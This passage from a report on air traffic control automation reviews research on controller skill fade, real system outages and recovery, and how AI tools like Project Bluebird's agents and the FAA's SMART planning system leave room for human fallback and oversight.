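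Even a modest loss of skill could matter. In the first section's example, a controller who reacts to the short-term alert and turns both aircraft has 6 to 12 seconds to spare if deciding and speaking take 12 to 18 seconds. If skill fade made that step 50% longer, the controller would have at most 6 seconds to spare and could be up to 3 seconds too late.

### Five military controllers tested twice

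ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone (2022), in *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, tested five Dutch military approach controllers, who guide aircraft towards an airport. Each worked a version of the hardest examination scenario for the job. At the end, the runway's landing guidance failed, and the controller had to guide an aircraft in by radar and radio, a procedure controllers rarely use. An instructor marked the work out of ten, with six as the acceptable level. The controllers could then take refresher sessions, and those below standard had to. The second test followed after two to four months without further simulator training.

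The average mark was 7.0 both times. For complex traffic it fell from 6.8 to 6.2, and for the radar-guided approach it rose from 7.4 to 7.6. The group was too small for statistical tests, but the individual marks for complex traffic are informative:

| Controller | Time since complex traffic, first test | Mark | Time since complex traffic, second test | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor, novice level | 18 months | 7 | 3.5 months | 5 |
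| Instructor, expert level | 18 months | 5 | 3.5 months | 7 |
| Student | 3 months | 7 | 2 months | 6 |
| Licensed controller | Still working | 7 | Still working | 7 |
| Licensed controller | Still working | 8 | Still working | 6 |

Only the instructors and the student had a real break from complex traffic, and their average mark fell from 6.3 to 6.0. The two licensed controllers handled real traffic throughout, but their average fell from 7.5 to 6.5. Daily practice is very unlikely to have made them worse, so marks must vary by a point or more for other reasons. For instance, the licensed controllers found the simulator unlike their usual equipment, and the novice instructor had slept less than usual before the second test.

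ten Hove and colleagues concluded that controllers at intermediate or expert level should keep their skills for at least four months. Their data hardly support this, because both intermediate controllers were still working and the only expert had taken five refresher sessions after the first test. The expert's first mark is more interesting. After 18 months away from complex traffic, a highly experienced controller fell below the acceptable level, then regained it after the refresher sessions and kept it for three and a half months. The other instructor had been away just as long and scored 7, so these two cases can't establish a rate of decay.

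The researchers also used an eye tracker to record how long each controller took to first look at a new flight. For the three who had a break, the average rose from 2 minutes 48 seconds to 3 minutes 18 seconds. This 30-second increase may not be a reliable measure of lost skill, because the tracker lost their gaze for between 10% and 45% of each session, and the expert slowed down the most while earning better marks.

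Skill loss may show up as extra effort before it causes errors. In the second test, the novice instructor needed 31 instructions for the radar-guided approach, compared with an average of 16, but still got a satisfactory mark. *Safety Issue Report* (2021), from the EU aviation safety agency EASA, explains that a person who is out of practice uses more attention on routine work and so has less to spare when something goes wrong. A controller could therefore pass a check in ordinary traffic and still struggle in an outage.

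### Controllers during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic cut traffic over Europe by up to 95% and put thousands of controllers out of practice at once. Austro Control (2021), the Austrian air traffic service provider, reported that controllers were not using key skills such as placing aircraft in holding stacks, where flights circle while they wait to land. EASA said in guidelines for controllers that long periods with sectors combined could weaken their knowledge of the coordination procedures they would need once the sectors reopened.

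In July 2020, four months into the downturn, Austro Control surveyed its controllers. *The Effect to Human Performance and Wellbeing* (Vink, 2021) reports that 94 replied, 28% of those invited. Two-thirds rated the mental demands of their work as low or very low, and 40% were worried about skill fade, but 89% believed they were still performing well and safely. Vink concluded from this survey, incident reports and a later survey of engineers that technical skills had not degraded, and credited simulator training, briefings and the staff's own efforts. Confidence had suffered more than skills. Some incident reports did mention controllers or other staff being "rusty" after long leave.

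Nobody tested the controllers' skills, however, and their own opinions of them may be unreliable. EASA warns that experienced staff may be especially likely to overestimate themselves after a break. A low number of serious incidents is also weak evidence that their skills held up. When traffic falls to a quarter, as it did in Austria by the end of March 2020, the number of possible pairs of aircraft falls to about a sixteenth. Controllers who had become twice as likely to mishandle a conflict would still make only about an eighth as many such errors. *Safely Navigating the Industry Restart*, a bulletin from the international federation of controllers' associations (IFATCA), noted that distancing rules had limited over-the-shoulder checks, so skill loss could go unnoticed.

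A good record from the pandemic is also less reassuring about years with automation because controllers in 2020 still separated aircraft by hand, even if there were few of them, and a resolver would take that practice away. Traffic also returned gradually after the pandemic, whereas in an outage controllers would get it all back at once. EASA expected controllers to refresh much of their skill through daily work as traffic grew, and NATS, the British provider, ran refresher courses beforehand (*Getting ready for regeneration*, 2021).

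### What airline pilots keep and lose

Airline pilots are the nearest comparison because many have spent most of their careers supervising automation. In a classic 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Well-learned hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, had declined surprisingly little, but thinking skills, such as remembering the next step or working out the aircraft's position, had deteriorated significantly.

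Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same split in 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged about 17,800 flying hours. All had learned to fly without an autopilot or navigation computer. Only two still practised flying without any automatic guidance, and none practised navigating by radio beacon, the older method that the computer replaced.

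The researchers took the systems away one at a time in a full simulator. When the pilots hand-flew an arrival without automatic guidance, they strayed significantly from 9% of their assigned courses, speeds and heights, compared with 3% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they had to navigate without the computer, only one of the 16 pilots avoided every significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum height.

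Stating the contrast that way exaggerates it a little, because each pilot had ten chances to make a navigation error. They made one on 17% of those chances, about twice the rate for hand-flying. The navigation errors were also much bigger. Pilots who missed an assigned height while hand-flying the arrival were off by about 730 feet on average, but those who missed one while navigating without the computer were off by nearly 4,700 feet, because they had read out the instruction to descend and then not descended.

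The pilots also had trouble diagnosing faults. The experimenters disabled the warning system and made the captain's or first officer's altimeter lag. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five never compared the lagging altimeter with the others, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 came close enough to a stall to trigger the stall warning, and half did so at least four times. Pilots who had sometimes practiced handling puzzling readings in training did no better, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

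These results are worrying for air traffic control because controllers need hardly any hand-eye skill beyond working a mouse, a keyboard and a radio switch. The rest of their job is keeping track of where everything is, working out what comes next and recognising when something is wrong, and the pilots struggled with these same tasks.

The comparison may not be so direct. Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before their years with automation, so some of the errors may reflect tasks that were always harder. The distinction between manual and thinking skills is also less clear. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual instrument approach and found that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills too.

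EASA, by contrast, considers step-by-step procedures the most vulnerable, especially long ones, and thinks that complex skills may last better if they are thoroughly practised and combine many abilities. Some of the pilots' errors, such as failing to set a course printed on the chart, look like lapses in procedure. On this view, the skill of searching a sector for conflicts should last relatively well, because it is a continuous task that experienced controllers have done for thousands of hours, and seldom-used outage procedures should fade first. The Dutch marks point slightly the other way, since performance in complex traffic got worse and performance on the rare procedure did not, but they are too noisy to be conclusive. EASA also says that research on the decay of complex skills is limited, particularly in aviation, and it relies partly on research from medicine and the military.

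What people do while the automation works may matter as much as the type of skill. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). With 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, and it doesn't show whether the mind-wandering or the poor navigation came first. Pilots who stop following the navigation may lose the skill, or those who were never good at it may find it less interesting. The first explanation would favour the active style of supervision seen in NASA's sector 38.

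### Learning manual control before or after the tools

Pilots and controllers who learned to work by hand have manual skills that can fade. In *A Preliminary Investigation of Training Order for Introducing NextGen Tools* (2011), Rorie, Kiken and colleagues at California State University, Long Beach, studied how to train new controllers when only some aircraft have a data link and automatic conflict detection. They interviewed 11 students after a 16-week course. Six had learned to control by voice and find conflicts themselves before they used the tools, and five had learned in the opposite order.

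All five students who began with the tools would have preferred to learn manual control first. They had felt unprepared for the mid-term test, even for routine radio calls, and said switching to manual work was like starting the course again. Some admitted they slacked off while the computer searched for conflicts. The manual-first students said they kept trying to find each conflict before the software did, even after they had the tools. These are opinions from a small class, but they suggest that the order of training affects the habit of searching as well as the skill.

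Vu, Kiken and colleagues (2013), in *Application of Part-Whole Training Methods*, measured performance and also found it better to teach manual skills first, except for students of higher aptitude, who coped well with learning everything together. They compared two existing class groups, so other differences between the classes may have affected the results. A later paper from the same laboratory summarises the study as finding the opposite, that weaker students benefited from learning everything together. The study's own abstract is the better guide, but the discrepancy is a reason not to base a training policy on this finding.

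That later paper is by Battiste, Choi and colleagues, in *The Effects of Early Training with Automation Tools*. They followed 24 students to see whether early use of the tools creates lasting dependence. In the first half of the course, one group handled traffic in which three-quarters of the aircraft had a data link, and the other had few such aircraft or none. The tests used an even mixture. The table shows the share of height changes that students gave by voice:

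| Early experience with the tools | Mid-term | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 56% | 55% |
| A lot | 42% | 59% |

Students' early preference for the data link had disappeared by the end, probably because voice is faster. This is mildly reassuring, but Battiste and colleagues measured which method students chose, and the tools never failed, so the study did not test recovery from a failure. Even the group with the most automation had to control a quarter of its aircraft by hand from the start. Students who train entirely on automated traffic might not return to manual methods so easily.

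How the tools present traffic may also affect what students learn. *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control* reports signs that novices trained with a display meant to support their own reasoning thought more critically before acting. This delayed their actions but occasionally helped them solve unfamiliar conflicts. In a recovery, that extra thought could be worth the delay if the controller has three minutes left, but not if only 30 seconds remain.

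### Hours at the console and refresher training

Regulators try to prevent skill fade by requiring recent practice. Casner and colleagues note that pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments, which takes more thought. European controllers have to work a certain number of hours a year to stay qualified at a particular unit. Low traffic made this hard during the pandemic, and EASA suggested shorter shifts so that more controllers could stay current.

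Hours at the console are a reasonable measure of practice when controllers separate aircraft themselves. With an automatic resolver, a controller could meet the hours requirement every year without resolving a conflict by hand, so a rule for automated centres would have to count manual work separately or test it.

Controllers could get some practice by switching the tools off on quiet days, but failures are easiest to handle in light traffic. During the pandemic, EASA found that trainees working live traffic could not reach the required standard because there were too few aircraft. Practice for a busy sector therefore needs a simulator, with failures varied enough that controllers don't just memorize a few, as the pilots apparently had.

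We don't know how often controllers would need such sessions. Researchers could adapt the design of *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, in which people planned a flight by hand and then practised three more times, either by hand, with automation, or alternating between the two. A group of controllers who alternated would show whether occasional manual work is enough to preserve the skill, though the study would have to run for months or years.

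Instructors and assessors can also get out of practice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018) requires assessors of controllers' practical skills to have regular refresher training and to be, or have been, entitled to do the work they assess. Someone can therefore judge manual control years after last doing it. This does little harm as long as most assessors have long manual experience, but that will not last if manual work disappears.

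### Controllers who start with automation

Almost every professional in the experiments had learned to separate aircraft by hand, so their results apply to people who already have that skill. The Western Australian study found that manual skill predicts recovery, which suggests that people without that skill would do worse, although its participants were students.

Casner and colleagues similarly warn that their results may not hold if airlines emphasize manual flying less in initial training. EASA expects less experienced staff to lose skills sooner. Refresher training is designed to restore what someone once knew, as it may have done for the expert Dutch instructor. A controller who never became fluent would need the original training, which takes far longer than five sessions.

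Manual experience would disappear slowly enough to escape notice. If careers last 30 years and people retire at a steady rate, a third of a centre's controllers will have joined since the resolver was introduced after ten years, and half after 15. Controllers with long manual experience would face the first outages and might handle them well, which managers could take as proof that the arrangement is safe. A later outage of the same kind could go worse, even with identical software and traffic, because fewer controllers would have that experience.

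Rorie and colleagues suggest that students may have less need to learn today's methods as more aircraft carry the new equipment. That follows if controllers use manual control only for aircraft without the equipment. If they must also use it when the software fails, they will still need to learn it once every aircraft is equipped, but they would have no ordinary traffic to learn it on.

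## What real outages show

No airspace has yet run on fully automated separation, so nobody has had to recover from losing it. In real outages, controllers who still separate aircraft themselves lose radar, radio, telephone lines or support tools. These controllers are in practice and already know their traffic, so their record likely overstates how well people would cope after years of watching an automated system resolve conflicts. But some real outages have blanked the radar picture, which a failed resolver would leave intact, so controllers in those outages can be worse off in that respect.

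### Recovery as controllers and engineers describe it

Shorrock and Straeter (2004) studied such failures for EUROCONTROL in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 31 people at four European centres. They then set aside one interview, with a military controller, to make the rest easier to compare. Nine of the 31 were controllers. Most of the others were supervisors, engineers and technical managers, whose part in a recovery rarely appears in experiments.

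Recovery starts when somebody notices or suspects that something is wrong. The controller then works out which information is still reliable and how the fault affects the traffic, while the engineer looks for the cause. Next, the controller keeps the aircraft apart without the lost function, and the engineer repairs it. Both check whether their actions have worked, and try again if not. A controller who is short of time may act before understanding the fault.

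Some failures are obvious. At one centre, when the radar picture freezes, a yellow cross appears over it. A dead radio may give no sign until the controller tries to speak. The hardest faults to detect produce information that is wrong but believable. If the labels of two aircraft swap places, the controller may find out only when the wrong aircraft obeys an instruction. Shorrock and Straeter expected such faults to make up a growing share of failures as hardware became more reliable and centres used more software.

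All four centres had written procedures for aircraft emergencies, but only two had them for failures of their own systems. One centre told its newer controllers that a total loss of radar was impossible, and did not train them for it. Another had already lost all its radar for 100 seconds. That case is one of four in the study that show what controllers fell back on:

| Outage | What failed | How long | What kept aircraft safe |
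|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, January 1999 | Power, for under a second, which brought down communications and radar displays | Over 30 minutes for communications, 45 to 75 for radar displays | Emergency radio and paper strips, within a few minutes |
| Sydney, July 2000 | Main and backup power | 2 minutes, plus 10 to restart the computers | Pilots talking to one another, and holding patterns fixed in advance |
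| A European centre | All radar | 100 seconds | Early-morning traffic, with no need for restrictions |
| A European centre | Sixty communication lines, including links to airports and backup radio | 6 to 8 hours | Light traffic |

In the last case, the controllers had always called the airports with speed-dial buttons and did not have the phone numbers, so supervisors had to provide them. The Sydney failure came at a busy time. Fixed holding patterns are especially useful in such a failure because pilots can fly them without hearing from a controller.

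Shorrock and Straeter also describe a rare experiment on outages, by Low and Donohoe (2001), who cut off either all radar or only the call signs and heights during training exercises for two London sectors. When the call signs and heights disappeared, controllers searched the display more slowly and concentrated on the areas around Heathrow and Gatwick. When all radar failed, they kept scanning the blank screen for a while. Their awareness declined as the failure continued, mainly because they lost track of where aircraft were. Controllers who lose only a conflict probe can still rebuild their awareness by studying the radar display.

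The study produced the Recovery from Automation Failure Tool (RAFT), which is meant for systems still in development. A group of staff takes a possible failure and works through its causes, the function it would disrupt, how many aircraft it would expose and for how long, how people would recover, and what the outcome would be. At each step they consider conditions such as workload, training and staffing. The group can analyse only the failures it thinks of. Shorrock and Straeter proposed checking the tool's predictions against recoveries in simulations or in service.

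### Twenty factors and one indicator

Branka Subotic, a researcher at Imperial College London, tried to quantify the conditions for recovery. *Equipment failures in ATC* (Subotic, Ochieng and Majumdar, 2005) used operational reports from two countries to suggest a safety target for aviation in 2020, and estimated how much of the permitted risk could come from air traffic control equipment. *Recovery from equipment failures in ATC* (Subotic, Ochieng and Straeter, 2007) then combined research from several industries with interviews of controllers to find out what affects a controller's recovery.

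In *Controller recovery from equipment failures in air traffic control*, Subotic, Schuster and colleagues (2014) combined 20 "recovery influencing factors" into a single figure, the Recovery Context Indicator, and validated the method in simulation exercises at one centre. A centre could use it to compare possible improvements, such as more training or better procedures, before anything fails. But the indicator rates the conditions for recovery, not how long recovery takes, so it can't show whether a controller would have any time to spare. Because the method was validated at only one centre, it is also unclear how well it works with other equipment and procedures.

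### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A passenger Tupolev and a cargo Boeing 757 collided at night near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at flight level 360 under the control of the Zurich centre. According to the German accident investigators, technicians working on the centre's systems had put radar processing into a fallback mode. The controller still had a radar picture and radio, but the display no longer showed the short-term conflict alert. The main telephone system was also off, and the backup line was faulty.

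One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. He was also guiding a late arrival into Friedrichshafen and trying to telephone the airport. Controllers in Karlsruhe received an alert on their own system about two minutes before the collision, but could not reach Zurich by telephone. The Zurich controller noticed the conflict unaided and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Zurich's system sounded an audible alert 11 seconds later, but nobody in the control room heard it.

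Even without the contradictory command from the on-board system, 43 seconds left almost no margin. In the Swedish data from the first section, aircraft take about 20 seconds to begin responding and then 23 seconds to descend 1,000 feet at the average rate. A typical descent would therefore have restored vertical separation just as the two aircraft met, provided the other aircraft stayed level.

The controller lost a safety net that would normally have been silent, and no blank screen or warning message revealed the loss. A missing alert looked the same as having no conflicts. Shorrock and Straeter found the same weakness at one of the centres they studied, where switching to a single radar source also disabled the short-term alert. Such a fallback mode removes the controller's protection against a missed conflict when the equipment is least reliable.

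Traffic was light that night, so reducing traffic can be expected to give only limited protection. Two aircraft can collide even in light traffic if the controller is busy elsewhere.

### How Swanwick cut its traffic in 2014

The outage at the British centre at Swanwick on 12 December 2014 is closer to a loss of separation software, because area controllers there had used a conflict probe daily since 2011. The centre lost the server that distributes flight data to their workstations. Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014*, report that controllers switched to manual decision-making to keep aircraft apart. This suggests they could no longer rely on the probe, which needs flight data to predict paths.

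A fault dating from the 1990s made the main server check the number of controller and supervisor roles in use against a limit of 151 instead of the true limit of 193. With 153 in use, the server shut down. A backup server should have taken over, as it could have if a part had broken, but it had the same fault and also shut down when it processed the same command from the same workstation.

Supervisors started cutting traffic within minutes:

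| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:44 | Both servers fail and warnings appear at the workstations |
| 14:48 | Swanwick tells Gatwick to stop all departures |
| 14:55 | Departures have stopped at all London airports |
| 15:00 | Airports across Europe hold flights planned through the affected airspace |
| 15:49 | The system returns, without its backup |
| 15:55 | Supervisors begin to ease the restrictions |
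| 20:30 | The last restriction ends |

A loudspeaker call also brought all available operational staff to the control rooms. The panel found no evidence that any aircraft had lost separation. Although NATS helped set up the enquiry and supplied its secretariat, the finding is still the best evidence that a service can lose a major support system in busy traffic and keep aircraft apart. The outage delayed 353 flights by a total of 14,863 minutes, about 42 minutes each, and caused roughly 150 cancellations.

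For about 40 minutes, staff were unsure which system had failed, although the warnings on their screens were correct. They feared that a second system was affected and at first restricted traffic more than they needed to. This made the disruption worse, but it also shows that stopping traffic works even before anyone knows what has failed.

One centre in the EUROCONTROL study has a similar plan for losing its flight data. It sets a "zero flow rate", which stops new traffic from entering its airspace, and recalls all staff so that one controller can talk to pilots while another writes the paper strips. If the data has not returned after six minutes, the centre declares manual operations. Managers then raise the flow step by step to a level that controllers can handle. Returning to the electronic system adds so much work that managers may have to cut traffic to zero again or delay the switch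 until late at night.

The plan depends on people outside the control room. *ANSP Preparation for Emergency, Degraded modes of Operation and Unusual Situations*, guidance for air traffic service providers, recommends telling Europe's central flow managers as early as possible so that they can limit traffic quickly. It also says that checklists and emergency telephone numbers are useful only if staff keep them up to date.

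### Newark's approach controllers in 2025 and 2026

Since 2024, controllers in Philadelphia have guided aircraft approaching and leaving Newark, one of New York's three main airports. Their radar and radio both depend on telecommunications lines. On 28 April 2025 they lost radar and radio, and a working paper for ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, describes them as "effectively blind for over 90 seconds". A second failure of about the same length followed early on 9 May.

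An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers just over 6 miles in 90 seconds, about twice the 3-mile minimum common near airports. During those 90 seconds, the controllers could neither see a conflict nor tell a pilot to turn. Separation depended on the instructions they had already given, on the pilots and on the on-board collision avoidance systems. Controllers can't shorten a recovery by being faster or more skilled if they can't see or speak to the aircraft.

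After the April failure, the FAA ordered a ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off, and greatly reduced the flow of traffic. More than 1,000 flights were late or cancelled over the following days. Later that spring, while a runway was also closed for rebuilding, the agency limited Newark to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour. Several controllers had taken medical leave for acute stress after the 90-second outage, which left fewer people to handle the next one.

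The lines failed again on 21 September 2026. Bohrer and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights*, report that railway construction workers accidentally cut a backup fibre-optic line and that Newark temporarily lost radar communications with aircraft. The primary line must also have been out, since losing only the backup would not have interrupted service. The FAA again protected the aircraft in the air by keeping others on the ground. The outage disrupted hundreds of flights, according to PBS News' *Air traffic control calamity disrupts hundreds of U.S. flights* (2026).

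### The nationwide ground stop of 13 November 2026

Less than two months later, the FAA stopped departures at every American airport. The agency blamed communication issues at several en-route centres, according to a statement quoted in *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026). FAA administrator Bryan Bedford later said that unstable radio frequencies had affected as many as 17 of the country's 22 centres. It was the second nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). The other, in January 2023, followed the failure of a system that sends notices to pilots.

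Accounts of the cause differ. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that a contractor had been replacing old copper wire with fibre, and that more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had then overloaded equipment. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites sources who said that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash. CBS said the ground stop lasted about five hours, while Bohrer and D'Innocenzio said it lasted more than four. Neither figure measures how long any controller was without radio or radar.

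The gaps were intermittent, so controllers still had radio and radar some of the time. But a controller who hears no reply may not know whether the pilot received the instruction. Duffy said that aircraft already in the air landed safely using "well-known procedures". Officials ordered the stop out of caution, according to the Associated Press' *FAA says air travel is safe as airlines clear backlog* (2026). Safe landings are a weak test of recovery, because two aircraft can lose separation and still land normally.

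Experts interviewed by Bohrer and D'Innocenzio listed other backups. Pilots can talk to nearby pilots, see surrounding aircraft on their own equipment and, on many aircraft, use a satellite phone. A control tower can signal pilots with beams of light. These methods help crews avoid one another and land, but none would let an en-route controller manage a full sector.

### Aircraft already in the air

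In each of the recent cases, stopping or reducing traffic was a main defence. Controllers then had to separate only the aircraft already flying, in numbers they were used to handling. A ground stop does not directly affect those aircraft. At Swanwick, so many flights kept landing at Heathrow after departures stopped that the airport began to run out of parking stands.

The same defence would be much weaker in a sector that only software could manage. Suppose that a sector with a normal limit of 18 aircraft holds three times as many, and that each takes 15 minutes to cross it. Suppose also that the flights entering it took off anywhere from a few moments to an hour earlier, with every time in that range equally common. If the software fails, the number of aircraft in the sector falls like this:

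| Minutes after the failure | If only departures stop | If no aircraft may enter the sector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 54 |
| 5 | 53 | 36 |
| 10 | 51 | 18 |
| 15 | 47 | 0 |
| 30 | 34 | 0 |
| 45 | 20 | 0 |

With only a ground stop, the sector takes about 48 minutes to fall to 18 aircraft. Closing the sector to all traffic cuts that to 10 minutes, which is still long given that NASA's participants had nearly one loss of separation a minute when they resolved conflicts by hand at 3x. Today's controllers already have a manageable number of aircraft when an outage begins, so they don't have to wait for traffic to drop.

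The conflicts that the resolver had already dealt with would give controllers about eight minutes. If the sector closed immediately, it could have held at most 38 aircraft when the software failed and still be down to 18 by then. If closing it took four minutes, as long as Swanwick took to reach Gatwick, the maximum would be 24. With only a ground stop, it would be 18, the same as today's limit.

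On these assumptions, traffic reduction could protect a sector at somewhat more than today's density, but not at three times that density. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, had warned planners more generally not to make changes that would destroy the system's ability to recover from failures without accidents. They credited its record of doing so to its many redundant parts and the smooth communication between its operators.

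Even a limit of 38 or 24 works only if a controller who has been watching the software can take over 18 aircraft at once, and if neighbouring sectors can hold the flights turned away. In a failure as widespread as the one in November 2026, controllers in many of those sectors would be trying to empty their own airspace at the same time.

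## Human fallback in the AI tools now entering air traffic control

In recent outages, controllers could manage the aircraft already in the air because they had been separating them all along. Britain's Project Bluebird is developing software agents that could take over separation. In the United States, the FAA has introduced SMART, a planning tool that leaves separation to controllers but can influence how much traffic reaches them. The developers of both expect people to work alongside the software, but there is little published evidence on how well those people could manage if it failed.

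### Project Bluebird's two agents

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's tests of two prototype agents in a detailed simulation. These agents control a whole sector, whereas the Maastricht plan would give software only the simpler flights.

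The Hawk agent follows a decision tree of rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and talking to instructors. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to their cruising heights. Falcon represents each aircraft's planned path as a series of points and heights. It adjusts these through repeated trials to find an efficient plan that keeps the aircraft separated and gets each one to its agreed exit.

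Instructors found Hawk's techniques more recognisable than Falcon's. Falcon was more likely to choose highly optimised paths than the orderly, repeatable methods that controllers learn. In a recovery, a controller who took over from Falcon might therefore need longer to work out where the aircraft were going and why, even if Falcon's plan was more efficient.

### An examination written for trainees

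New NATS controllers start with a five-month course in which they work about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. The Bluebird team recreated the exercises for software. Developers could use the practice exercises freely, but the team kept the three examination exercises hidden, as the college does with its trainees.

Each examination exercise lasts 30 minutes. An instructor watches, grades each area of competence on a four-point scale and writes down the reasons. A certified assessor then reads all three reports and judges each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every area to pass, and neither agent has passed yet. The table shows which areas the assessor judged satisfactory:

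| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hawk improved after its developers changed it to identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. The agents failed on safety even though the assessors' comments recorded no losses of separation for either one. They objected that the agents had not *ensured* separation, which NATS teaches trainees to do by giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction is given.

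Suppose the pilot of an aircraft at flight level 300 wants to climb to level 380, and in three and a half minutes the aircraft will pass close to another at level 350. If it climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will be 2,000 feet above the other aircraft by then, so clearing it to level 380 creates no predicted conflict. But at only 1,500 feet a minute, it will be just 250 feet above, and somebody has to notice the slow climb in time. The fail-safe instruction is to climb to level 340, which keeps it 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, and go higher once they have passed.

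This standard is the part of the examination most relevant to recovery, although Carvell and colleagues did not design it as a test of fallback. If an agent that always met it suddenly stopped, the aircraft already under its control would stay separated for a while without new instructions, giving the controller time to learn the traffic. The protection would not last, because new aircraft would keep entering the sector, and it would not help if a pilot left an assigned height. An agent that fails on safety can't be relied on to provide this time.

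### No handover in the tests

In the Bluebird tests, "human-in-the-loop" means that people examine the agent, rather than control the traffic as they did in NASA's simulations. The agent controls the sector alone for the full half hour, and nobody takes over from it. Carvell and colleagues also left communication and human factors out of the grading, though they call translating human factors for machines a critical part of their future work.

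The tests therefore measure how often a person might have to step in, but not whether that person could. A better agent seems to need less backup, but controllers would also check it less if the experiments on complacency are right.

A handover could also be harder in practice than in the simulation, because the simulator lets an agent send several instructions at once, whereas a controller has to give them one at a time over the radio. If an instruction and the pilot's reply take ten seconds, a controller can give at most six a minute, so no controller could take over a sector by voice from an agent that routinely gives ten. Limiting the agent's rate of instructions would prevent this but reduce capacity somewhat.

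The researchers could add a handover to the examination with little new equipment. They could stop the agent halfway through an exercise, without warning, and have a qualified controller finish the exercise while instructors graded the result as usual. They would also have to record how long the controller took to give the first effective instruction, since the grades don't include it. Other controllers could work the same exercise from the beginning for comparison.

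Instructors' grades seem consistent enough to use for comparing handovers. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs controlled by trainees or agents. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, far better than chance, and they agreed as well about agents as about trainees. They still disagreed somewhat, so a comparison of handovers would need several instructors or many runs.

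### SMART plans traffic and does not separate it

The FAA began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) in a limited mode around Washington on 21 September 2026 and extended it to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres on 10 November. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity and recommend new routes or departure times.

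The FAA's undated fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the tool a "planning layer" and states that controllers remain responsible for separation. It also says the tool will identify "potential conflicts before they occur", but these appear to be clashes between flight plans and available capacity, not pairs of aircraft about to lose separation. SMART is therefore not a conflict probe or a resolver, and a controller would not have to recover from its failure in the way NASA's participants did.

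If SMART stopped, planners could go back to the FAA's existing systems, which it works alongside. Bad advice could be a bigger problem than an outage. If SMART underestimated demand and planners sent 22 aircraft into a sector with a limit of 18, the number of possible pairs of aircraft would rise by about half, from 153 to 231. The controller would have more conflicts to find and less empty airspace to resolve them in. SMART could therefore cause the density problem that concerned the National Research Council, even though it never gives instructions to pilots.

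The FAA also wants SMART to make the most of existing capacity and create room for new operators. That could bring sectors closer to their limits for more of the day, leaving controllers less slack when something else fails. But reducing traffic was a main defence in recent outages, and a good planning tool might help managers do it faster. SMART runs in the cloud, so it would help only if its connections survived the outage.

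### Who can reject the advice

SMART's output passes through several people before it can affect an aircraft. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), specialists at the SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them.

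Accounts differ on who can reject the recommendations. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that controllers can "choose to heed or ignore" them, while the FAA gives that choice to local leadership. In a letter of 9 October published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers asked whether controllers and traffic specialists could override a recommendation after their managers had accepted it. Controllers can presumably still turn any aircraft to keep it separated, but that doesn't mean they can refuse the extra traffic.

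Having several reviewers helps only if each of them checks. Suppose three reviewers would each catch half of all bad recommendations. One in eight gets through if they check independently, but half do if the later two trust the first. The lawmakers raised this risk, citing research on automation bias, which is people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice, especially when they are overworked.

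People reviewing SMART's advice have more time than a controller facing a late conflict, because much of the advice concerns flights that have not yet taken off. A planner may have minutes or hours to question a route. The experiments on accepting bad recommendations are more relevant to such decisions than the hidden-traffic and late-conflict experiments, which have little bearing on them.

The FAA reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, or fewer than four a day over 50 days, saving an average of 10 minutes each. The figure doesn't include how many recommendations people rejected, which would be a better sign of whether they were checking them. A rejection rate as low as the 3% of suggestions that NASA's participants changed at 3x could mean that SMART's advice was excellent or that nobody was checking it closely.

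### What lawmakers asked the FAA

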